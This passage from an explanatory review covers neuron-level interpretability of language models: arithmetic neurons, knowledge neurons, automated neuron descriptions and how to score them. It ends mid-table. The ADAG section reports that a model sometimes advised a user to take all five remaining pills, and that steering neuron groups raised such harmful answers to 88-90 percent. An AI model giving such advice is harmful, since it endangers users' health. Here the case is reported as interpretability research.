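Some computations depend on a group of neurons, none of which represents the answer alone. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about weekdays and hours.

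To find these neurons, the researchers first looked for a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. They trained these directions so that copying only the part of the vector along them from one prompt to another would change the model's answer in the expected way. The answer appeared at the last token, just after the MLP in layer 18.

They then calculated what share of the length of each neuron's output weights lay along these directions. For 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, the share was above 0.4. Finally, they set either these 28 neurons or all the other neurons in the layer to zero:

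| Task | Accuracy of the intact model | 28 neurons set to zero | All others in layer 18 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The first ablation shows that the model relies heavily on the 28 neurons. The second shows that they account for most of this layer's contribution to the tasks, and that removing far more neurons from the same layer does much less damage. For questions about 13 to 24 months ahead, setting the other neurons to zero even raised accuracy from 64.9 to 70.8 percent.

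Each of the 28 neurons responds to the sum in a repeating pattern, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One of the two neurons with a period of 2 fires when the sum is odd, and the other when it is even. When the researchers set only these two to zero, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the sum was even, or even when it was odd.

The neurons with a longer period work together like arrows on a dial. For a sum n and a period T, their combined output points at an angle of

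360° × n / T

For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. On the dial with period 10, 22 is 2.2 turns, which ends at 72 degrees. The sums 2, 12 and 32 end at the same angle, so this dial gives only the last digit. The dials with longer periods help to distinguish these sums.

Some of the neurons also use their two sets of input weights to respond to different numbers in the question. On questions about hours, neuron 8887 has a high gate reading when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. Its up reading responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. Multiplying the two readings combines information about both numbers. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the two numbers between their gate and up readings in this way on questions about hours.

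Feucht and colleagues think they probably left some neurons with long periods out of the group. They chose the 0.4 threshold by eye, and when they kept only the 28 neurons, most of the additional mistakes involved large numbers. They also didn't work out how later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

### Do neurons store facts?

Dai and colleagues made the more ambitious claim that BERT stores individual facts in a few "knowledge neurons". To find them, they used integrated gradients with 20 steps and several differently worded prompts for each fact. They kept neurons that scored highly on most of the prompts, which was meant to exclude any that responded only to a particular wording. They found an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two facts about capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while unrelated facts shared almost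 none.

As well as setting these neurons to zero, the researchers doubled their activations, which raised the probability of the correct answer by 31 percent on average. They also tried to replace facts by changing each neuron's output weights:

new w_out = w_out − t + 8t′

Here t is the embedding of the old answer and t′ is the embedding of the new one. The edit changed the model's answer in 48.5 percent of cases, and the intended answer ranked first in 34.4 percent. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7 percent of answers and never produced the intended one.

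These results show that the neurons influence the answer. The edit is weaker evidence that they store the fact, because it writes the new answer directly into their output weights. Any neuron that fires on the question could promote the new answer after such an edit, whatever effect it had before.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the claim by applying the same search to grammar. They looked for neurons behind BERT's choice between singular words like "this" and plural words like "these", and found one for each. The plural neuron appeared for every noun tested with "these" or "those". These grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the knowledge neurons and just as easy to locate. A successful search therefore doesn't show that a neuron has anything to do with facts.

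Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which more often goes with plural nouns but can describe a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

They also objected that the effects were too small. Suppressing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices. For facts, they cited an evaluation of two other models in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 percent of the time. These success rates are compatible with the probability changes Dai and colleagues measured. If the correct answer has a probability of 60 percent, a 29 percent reduction leaves it at about 43 percent, which may still be higher than any other answer.

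ROME, a more powerful editing method that changes the weights of a whole MLP layer, succeeded on more than 96 percent of the facts Niu and colleagues tested in GPT-2 XL, but the changes often didn't carry over to other ways of expressing the same fact. After an edit made Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

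Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely to follow others, and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. Their examples are good evidence against the idea that the model stores a fact in a single location and uses that location however the question is worded. But the examples don't rule out that the model stores the same fact in several places, each used for different wordings. In that case, an edit to one place would similarly fail for wordings that use another.

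## How do language models write explanations of neurons?

When Choi and colleagues had an experienced researcher describe neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by hand, each description took about 3.6 minutes. At that rate, one person would need about 55,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work, to describe both polarities of all 458,752 neurons. Language models therefore now write most neuron descriptions.

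A language model can write something plausible about almost any set of passages, so researchers also need a way to tell good descriptions from bad ones. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had one model write a description of a neuron and another predict the neuron's activations from it. They judged the description by how accurately the second model predicted the activations. Most later methods build on this idea.

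### Explain, simulate, score

Bills and colleagues worked at OpenAI and described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, both as the explainer that writes the descriptions and as the simulator that predicts activations from them. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give a walk-through of the method:

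1. Run GPT-2 XL on about 50,000 passages and keep the 20 with the neuron's highest activations.
2. Show the explainer these passages along with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the simulator the description and some passages without activations. For every token, it predicts how strongly the neuron fires.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

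The explainer's prompt listed one token per line, followed by a tab and its activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. The simulator used the same scale, but its predictions could be fractional because each was an average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If it gave "8" a probability of 70 percent and "6" 30 percent, the simulated activation was 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4.

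The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated activations s and the real activations a:

score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages, and the sums run over all tokens in the test passages. Suppose we test two descriptions of an invented neuron on one short passage:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "drinks" | Simulated from "verbs" |
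|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drank | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| coffee | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| with | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| milk | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.93** | **−0.15** |

"Drinks" scores well even though the prediction for "milk" is much too high. Doubling every simulated activation wouldn't change the score, because correlation depends on the pattern, not the scale. So the simulator doesn't need information about how large the neuron's activations usually are.

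A description's score also depends on which passages are used to test it. Most neurons rarely fire strongly, so a random sample of passages may contain hardly any strong activations to predict. But if all the passages strongly activate the neuron, the test can't show whether the description is too broad. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a score on a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

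They considered a stricter test, too. Ablation scoring replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs, and measures how much this changes the model's predictions. It then compares the change with the one caused by mean ablation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with average activation)

If the simulated activations change the predictions by 0.02 and the average activation changes them by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This score takes much more computation than the correlation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

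### The first results

The method produced a description for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, but most of them were poor. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 percent, had a description that scored 0.8 or higher, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting. The average score was about 0.15. Scores were lower in later layers and for larger models.

One possible reason is that GPT-4 wasn't good enough at describing neurons. People wrote better descriptions than it did, and stronger explainer models got higher scores. Scores also rose when GPT-4 had to think of possible counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

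The neurons themselves may also be hard to describe. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may need more than one description, and some neurons may represent concepts that people have no words for. Bills and colleagues looked for directions in activation space that are easier to describe than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 describe it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, and then repeated these steps with the adjusted direction. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average on the mixed passages, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

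GPT-4 could describe some directions in the layer well, which suggests that its poor descriptions of neurons were partly due to the neurons themselves. But the comparison favours the directions, because the procedure adjusts them to match their descriptions and leaves the neurons' weights unchanged.

### A description for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They made four main changes.

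**Marking tokens in the text.** A passage is hard to read as a list of tokens and activations, and Choi and colleagues found that the explainer also had difficulty with this format. They instead kept the passage as ordinary text and put double curly brackets around the tokens with high activations. The explainer's descriptions scored higher, even though it no longer received the exact activations.

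The explainer was GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. For each polarity, it wrote many descriptions from slightly different prompts, each containing 10 to 20 of the neuron's top-activating passages. The simulator then scored each description on 25 new passages, 20 top-activating and 5 random, and the best description was kept.

The candidates could differ enormously in quality. For neuron L31/N8883, the word-fragment neuron described earlier, five sample descriptions of the positive side had these scores:

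| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB", "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Delimited terms, especially technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The second description comes close to the pattern but misses the lower-case examples. The third is wrongly based on the meaning of fragments such as "stab". The word "delimited" in the fourth may refer to the curly brackets in the prompt, which have nothing to do with the neuron. With only one attempt, the explainer could easily have produced one of the bad descriptions.

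This approach works best when the candidates are varied. Showing the explainer more than one solved example lowered the scores, and so did asking it to reason step by step before answering. Choi and colleagues think both changes made the candidates too similar. Each additional candidate helps less than the one before. The average score of the best candidate followed a power law in the number of candidates so closely that a curve fitted to the first 25 predicted the results for up to 50.

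**Training a faster simulator.** With 25 candidate descriptions per polarity and 25 test passages per candidate, describing the whole model requires more than 570 million simulated passages. Choi and colleagues found a general-purpose model too slow for this because it had to be large and needed a long prompt, so they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read a description and a passage and predict the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.

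The researchers wanted to train the simulator on accurate descriptions, but they needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. So they first trained one on randomly chosen candidate descriptions, used it to pick the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons, and then trained a second simulator on those descriptions.

Choi and colleagues trained a better explainer by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 neurons, then trained a copy of the model to produce the best one directly. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match the average score the trained copy reached with 50.

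The trained copy then wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each polarity of every neuron, and the best ones went into a public database. Choi and colleagues also used descriptions of 8,000 neurons from this database to train an explainer based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It scored slightly higher than the GPT-4o mini version, and it is small enough for other researchers to run.

Describing all the neurons cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. About three-quarters of this was spent on writing the descriptions and the rest on scoring them. EleutherAI, another nonprofit research group, estimated that its own method could describe 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 for about $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

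Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert on 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert was one of the researchers and had written better descriptions than three other people in a trial. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, with the automatic description scoring higher for 75 neurons. For a neuron that fires on text about reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error, the automatic description scored 0.83 and the human one 0.74.

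The expert could revise a description after seeing its score, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The simulator had also learned from descriptions written by a similar explainer, which might have given the automatic ones an advantage. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training as the simulator. Both averages were much lower, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34 for the human ones. A higher score may not mean that a description is more accurate.

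For the full set of neurons, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so the later layers weren't the hardest to describe, unlike those in GPT-2 XL. In some layers, including 14 to 18, the scores formed two separate clusters, one high and one low. An overall average would hide this difference between neurons the method describes well and those it describes badly.

### Including the effect on the output

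These descriptions all concern what makes a neuron fire. OpenAI's summary of its 2023 work gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gave the explainer information about a unit's effects. They tested two ways of doing this:

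- VocabProj projects the unit's output vector onto the vocabulary and shows the explainer the 50 tokens at each end of the list. This takes a single matrix multiplication.
- TokenChange sets the unit to a high activation while the model reads 32 short random passages. The explainer then sees the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

VocabProj captures only the direct effect on the logits, while TokenChange also includes effects that pass through later layers. Neither method requires searching a large text collection.

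A description of what activates a feature can complement a description of what the feature promotes. One learned feature fires on sentences about business and competition, but promotes words related to war. Both facts are needed to see that it helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used two tests. For the input test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers had the subject model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplified the unit, and then did the same with two random units. Another language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

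They tested 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along with learned features from several models. These were the pass rates for the neurons on the input test:

| Source of the description | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples, best of many candidates (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8% |
| Top-activating examples, one description | 85.6% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% |

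Descriptions based on effects did fairly well even though the explainer was given no passages that activated the neuron. This fits the earlier finding that many neurons write along directions similar to those they read. The test is also easier than simulation, because it compares only two averages and doesn't check individual tokens.

On the output test, the order reversed. For learned features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj descriptions passed 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent for descriptions based on top-activating examples. Giving the explainer both kinds of information generally worked best, and for these features it improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percent on both tests. It did not work best on the input test for the Llama neurons, where Choi and colleagues' descriptions stayed slightly ahead, probably because their method selects descriptions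 for how well they predict activations.

The output-based descriptions also helped find text that activates some "dead" features, which had never fired in earlier searches. A description of what such a feature promotes suggests what kind of text to try.

### Describing groups of neurons

Even a good description of one neuron explains little about an answer that depends on hundreds of them. To make sense of the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers had to read their descriptions and sort some of the neurons into groups by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both the sorting and the descriptions of the groups.

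ADAG starts with a set of related prompts and uses RelP to find the neurons that matter for the model's answers. For each neuron, it then calculates an attribution profile, which consists of an output contribution and an input attribution. For the output contribution, ADAG multiplies the activation by a gradient, as RelP does, but separately for each of the top five logits. The input attribution estimates how much each token in the prompt contributes to the activation:

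input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

Here a is the neuron's activation and xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token.

Highlighted activations show only where a neuron fires. A neuron that fires on "is" might be responding to "Dallas" several words earlier. Its input attribution would then be high for "Dallas". Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect predictions at much later tokens. In layer 0, the neuron that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

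To group the neurons, ADAG compares their profiles. Let A be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input attributions and C that of their output contributions, with negative values counted as zero:

similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

If A is 0.9 and C is 0.6, the similarity is 0.72. If the neurons respond to the same words (A is still 0.9) but C is −0.6, the similarity is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.15. This helps keep neurons with opposite effects out of the same group, where their effects would partly cancel out if they were steered together.

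ADAG describes each group's inputs and outputs separately. For the inputs, it uses Choi and colleagues' explainer and simulator, but highlights tokens with high attribution instead of high activation. For the outputs, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the contributions to each possible next token and writes a description, then uses the description to predict those contributions.

Arora and colleagues compared the results with an expert's descriptions of eight groups that they had put together by hand for the Dallas question. These are the simulation scores for three of the groups and the average of all eight:

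| Group | Inputs: expert | Inputs: model | Outputs: expert | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of eight groups | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The models matched the expert on inputs and did much better on outputs. They again had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of 20 candidates for each group.

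When Arora and colleagues ran the whole procedure on the state capital questions, the automatic groups behaved much like the handmade ones. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero changed the top answer to "Texas". Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent.

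They also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes led the model to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and can't remember which one to take next. In one answer, the model recommended taking all five at once. ADAG found a group of 13 neurons that fire on "pills" and steer the model towards a safe answer. Setting their activations to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28 to 88 percent, although 21 percent of answers were then incoherent. Doubling the activations of another group, triggered by the word "ridiculous", raised the share to 90 percent, and setting those activations to zero lowered it to 12 percent. The descriptions therefore helped identify which words in the prompt made the harmful answer more or less likely.

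ADAG still needs a person to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the medical advice. The descriptions apply only to the kind of prompts in the set.

### Training models to explain their own features

In all these methods, the explainer reads text or lists of tokens. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead gave the explainer the vector that defines a unit. They inserted the vector into the explainer's input in place of a token's embedding, asked what activates the unit, and trained the explainer to answer with an existing description of that unit. After training, the explainer can describe a new vector without example passages.

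Li and colleagues used learned features from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, not MLP neurons. In early experiments, explainers had trouble with vectors from other parts of the model. The researchers suspect that a vector has to come from the same kind of place as where they insert it. They insert it as a token embedding, and token embeddings are the starting values of the residual stream.

They wanted to know whether a model is better at describing its own features than those of another model. They trained several explainers and tested them on 1,550 features that they had left out of the training data. Another language model rated how closely each new description matched the existing one:

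| Explainer for Llama 3.1 8B's features | Match with existing description (out of 100) | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 40.1 | 0.36 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.34 |
| Existing description | 100 | 0.43 |

The trained explainers did more than copy the description of a similar feature. The descriptions Llama 3.1 8B wrote had a slightly higher simulation score than the existing descriptions it was trained on, which contain some errors.

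Li and colleagues call the advantage of self-explanation "privileged access". But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of Llama 3.1 8B, did just as well. Having similar internal vectors seems to help, and a model's vectors are naturally most similar to its own. Results from the 70-billion-parameter model support this interpretation. Its vectors have a different length, so it needed an extra conversion layer. When this layer started from random values, the match fell from 74.1 to 63.9.

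The advantage was clearest with little training data. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8 percent of the full set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 percent of its final match rating, while Qwen3 8B reached only 35 percent of its own. Researchers might therefore need the slower methods for only a small set of descriptions.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether activation patching would change a target model's answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. After training, Qwen3 8B predicted both correctly for its own answers 64 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a Llama model trained to predict Qwen's results and 5 percent for Qwen without this training. The researchers recommend checking such predictions with real interventions when the stakes are high.

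General-purpose models can now interpret some very small networks without special training or any record of activations. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a network's 17,253 weights as text and identify which video game the network had learned to play. For comparison, a single neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the test with Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and both named the right game in 12 out of 12 attempts. When the weights were shuffled, both models could only guess. However, the models seemed to rely mostly on the first layer, whose weights show where objects appear on the screen. When the researchers trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out the layout but mostly missed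 how the games worked.

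## How do we know whether an explanation is right?

The neuron description "fires on musical instruments" could mean that the neuron fires on every mention of an instrument, that it fires on nothing else, or that the model uses the neuron when it deals with instruments. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test.

If we treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron fires, we can measure how far it holds for all instruments and only for instruments:

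precision = (inputs that fit the description and make the neuron fire) / (inputs that fit the description)

recall = (inputs that fit the description and make the neuron fire) / (inputs that make the neuron fire)

Low precision means the description is too broad, and low recall means it is too narrow. Take an invented neuron that responds to string instruments. In a collection of 10,000 passages it fires on 100, of which 60 are about violins and 40 about guitars. Another 300 passages mention pianos, drums and other instruments, and the neuron stays silent on them. Here is how two descriptions of this neuron do:

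| | "Musical instruments" | "Violins" |
|---|---|---|
| Description fits, neuron fires | 100 | 60 |
| Description fits, neuron silent | 300 | 0 |
| Description doesn't fit, neuron fires | 0 | 40 |
| Description doesn't fit, neuron silent | 9,600 | 9,900 |
| **Precision** | 25% | 100% |
| **Recall** | 100% | 60% |

Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.40 for "musical instruments" and 0.75 for "violins".

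Suppose the neuron fires most strongly on violins, and someone checks the descriptions only on the 20 top-activating passages. All 20 are about violins, so both descriptions look perfect. Adding five random passages, as many tests do, hardly helps. Only 3 percent of passages mention an instrument that doesn't activate the neuron, so there is an 86 percent chance that none of the five will be such a passage.

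### Putting GPT-4's descriptions to the test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of error in GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly sampled 300 descriptions from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which should have been easy cases. They counted about 1,700 descriptions with such scores, while OpenAI's summary gives just over 1,000.

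To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, they searched a large text collection for tokens on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and threw out ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons did not fire on about a third of the inputs that matched their descriptions. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that about half of the inputs that made the neurons fire did not match the descriptions. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons. The descriptions therefore contained information about the neurons, but far less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

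GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. Another neuron, supposedly for "small or minor changes", fired about as strongly on words like "drastic" and "enormous". Most of the inputs that fell outside a description, though, had no clear connection with it.

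Explanations are hard to check partly because their wording is vague. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark, and the measured precision depends on the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

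They also tested whether the model uses the neurons for the concepts in their descriptions. They grouped neurons with similar descriptions, such as numbers, verbs or locations, and used activation patching on tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do. In one task, the model completes sentences like "The capital of Canada is". The researchers copied in the neurons' activations from a run on another country and counted how often the model named that other country's capital. They repeated this with growing shares of a layer's neurons, ranked in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, by how well each neuron's activation tracked the relevant words, and at random.

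On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Number neurons had somewhat more effect than random ones. Neurons ranked by how well they tracked the relevant words had far more, and in the first layer the top 20 percent of them accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The model therefore relied on neurons that track the relevant words, but the descriptions identified them poorly.

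A neuron can fail this test even if its description is accurate. Patching can only succeed if the neuron's activation differs between Canada and France. A neuron that fires equally on every country would fit the description "locations" perfectly, but swapping its activation would change nothing. The result counts against using such descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret it. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong about what makes the neurons fire.

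### What defenders of the simulation score can answer

Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a description scoring above 0.8 covers most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so an activation of 0.05 on a word unrelated to the description lowered recall as much as an activation of 8. A neuron contributes more to the residual stream when its activation is higher, which is a reason to give strong activations more weight. Atkinson and Feucht also note that people preferred the descriptions with higher simulation scores, which is some evidence that the score reflects their quality.

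Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a range so narrow that the correlation is weak evidence about whether a description scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.2.

A later comparison avoids that problem and still gives little support for the score. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had published. It measured whether text written to fit a description activates the neuron (clarity), whether natural passages that express the concept activate it more than other passages do (responsiveness), and whether it activates strongly only for the concept (purity). The tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness,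 and did worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own descriptions did much better on responsiveness and purity, but the team had used the same measures to help tune its prompts.

A high simulation score suggests that the description captures something about the neuron's strongest activations, but it is not good evidence that the neuron is inactive on text that doesn't fit the description.

### Cheaper tests

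Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced it with yes-or-no questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They worked mainly with learned features, but the tests apply equally to neurons.

In detection, a scoring model is given the description and a set of passages, and predicts which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the tokens that activate the unit. If a unit activates on "bank" only when it means a riverbank, the description "the word 'bank'" can still score well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token. It should score worse on detection if the test includes passages about financial banks. Using both tests can show whether a description gets the token right but the context wrong.

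Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 passages per feature, would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. The cheapest form of simulation would cost about $3,600.

The savings also make it possible to test a description on weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues took ten activating passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range and added 100 passages that did not activate it. Descriptions written from top-activating examples alone were good for ruling out the non-activating passages, but they missed more of the activating ones as the activations got weaker, which a test on only the top examples would not have shown.

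Their intervention score measures effects on the output instead. The researchers let the model write a continuation as usual, then another while they change the feature's activation. A second model reads each text, and the score is the average of

log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | ordinary text)

If the description is five times as probable after the altered text, the difference in log probability is ln 5, or about 1.6. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word endlessly, and that text is very easy to describe. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

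One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. In general, features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores, so a feature that seems meaningless from the passages that activate it may still have an effect we can describe.

Puri and colleagues ran a similar test by scaling neurons in Gemma 2 2B and checking whether the described concept appeared more often in the output. The average score was about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence against the neurons, because the researchers multiplied each neuron's current activation, which has little effect when that activation is close to zero. Learned features scored about 0.17, but the researchers set those to multiples of their maximum activation, which is a much stronger intervention.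 The measure also misses neurons that suppress a concept.

### Which measures notice a bad description?

A good measure should give a description a lower score after it has been deliberately made worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures this way in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. For each neuron, drawn from image and language models, they had a list of the inputs that contain the concept it responds to. They removed a random half of the list to imitate a description that is too narrow, and separately doubled the original list by adding random inputs to imitate one that is too broad. They then calculated the share of neurons for which the score fell noticeably.

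| Measure | Noticed "too narrow" | Noticed "too broad" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, evenly sampled inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |

Recall doesn't measure whether a description is too broad, because making a description cover more inputs never lowers its recall. The most common human check has this problem because it measures only recall. In this check, people look at top-activating examples and say whether the description fits them.

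Most of the other failures arise because neurons fire on few inputs. Detection is usually scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on inputs where the neuron fires and the accuracy on inputs where it is silent. Suppose we use it for the string-instrument neuron, with a scoring model that applies each description correctly. "Musical instruments" is right about all the passages that activate the neuron and about 97 percent of the silent ones, so it scores 98 percent. "Violins" scores 80 percent. "Musical instruments" therefore scores much higher, even though it is wrong three times out of four when it predicts that the neuron will fire. To avoid this, the silent passages need to include near misses, such as passages about pianos.

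Tests that use specially written sentences tend to err the other way. Sentences written to fit the explanation "violins" would all activate the neuron, but none would check whether it also responds to guitars. The input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which compares average activations on two sets of written sentences, has this weakness.

Correlation passes both checks when the inputs are an even sample of the text, and fails when half of them are top-activating. So the problem with the usual simulation score is the choice of passages, not the formula. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found such low F1 scores for highly rated descriptions. In a second experiment, on neurons whose correct description was known, correlation on an even sample was the best measure for telling right descriptions from wrong ones. It averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66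 when the inputs were a mix of top-activating and random ones.

A uniform random sample has to be large. If a neuron fires on one passage in 10,000, it takes about 200,000 passages to include 20 that activate it. A smaller sample can work if informative passages are picked more often and then given less weight. For example, a passage that was 50 times as likely to be picked as under uniform sampling counts for a fiftieth as much. In a study of image models, this method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth as many inputs.

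### Would the score come out the same again?

Even a sensible measure is of little use if it gives a different answer each time. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the procedure at a time and scored the same learned features again. Their reliability figure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score, and close to 0 if a feature's first score is no guide to its next one. These are the results for Apertus-8B, an open model:

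| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
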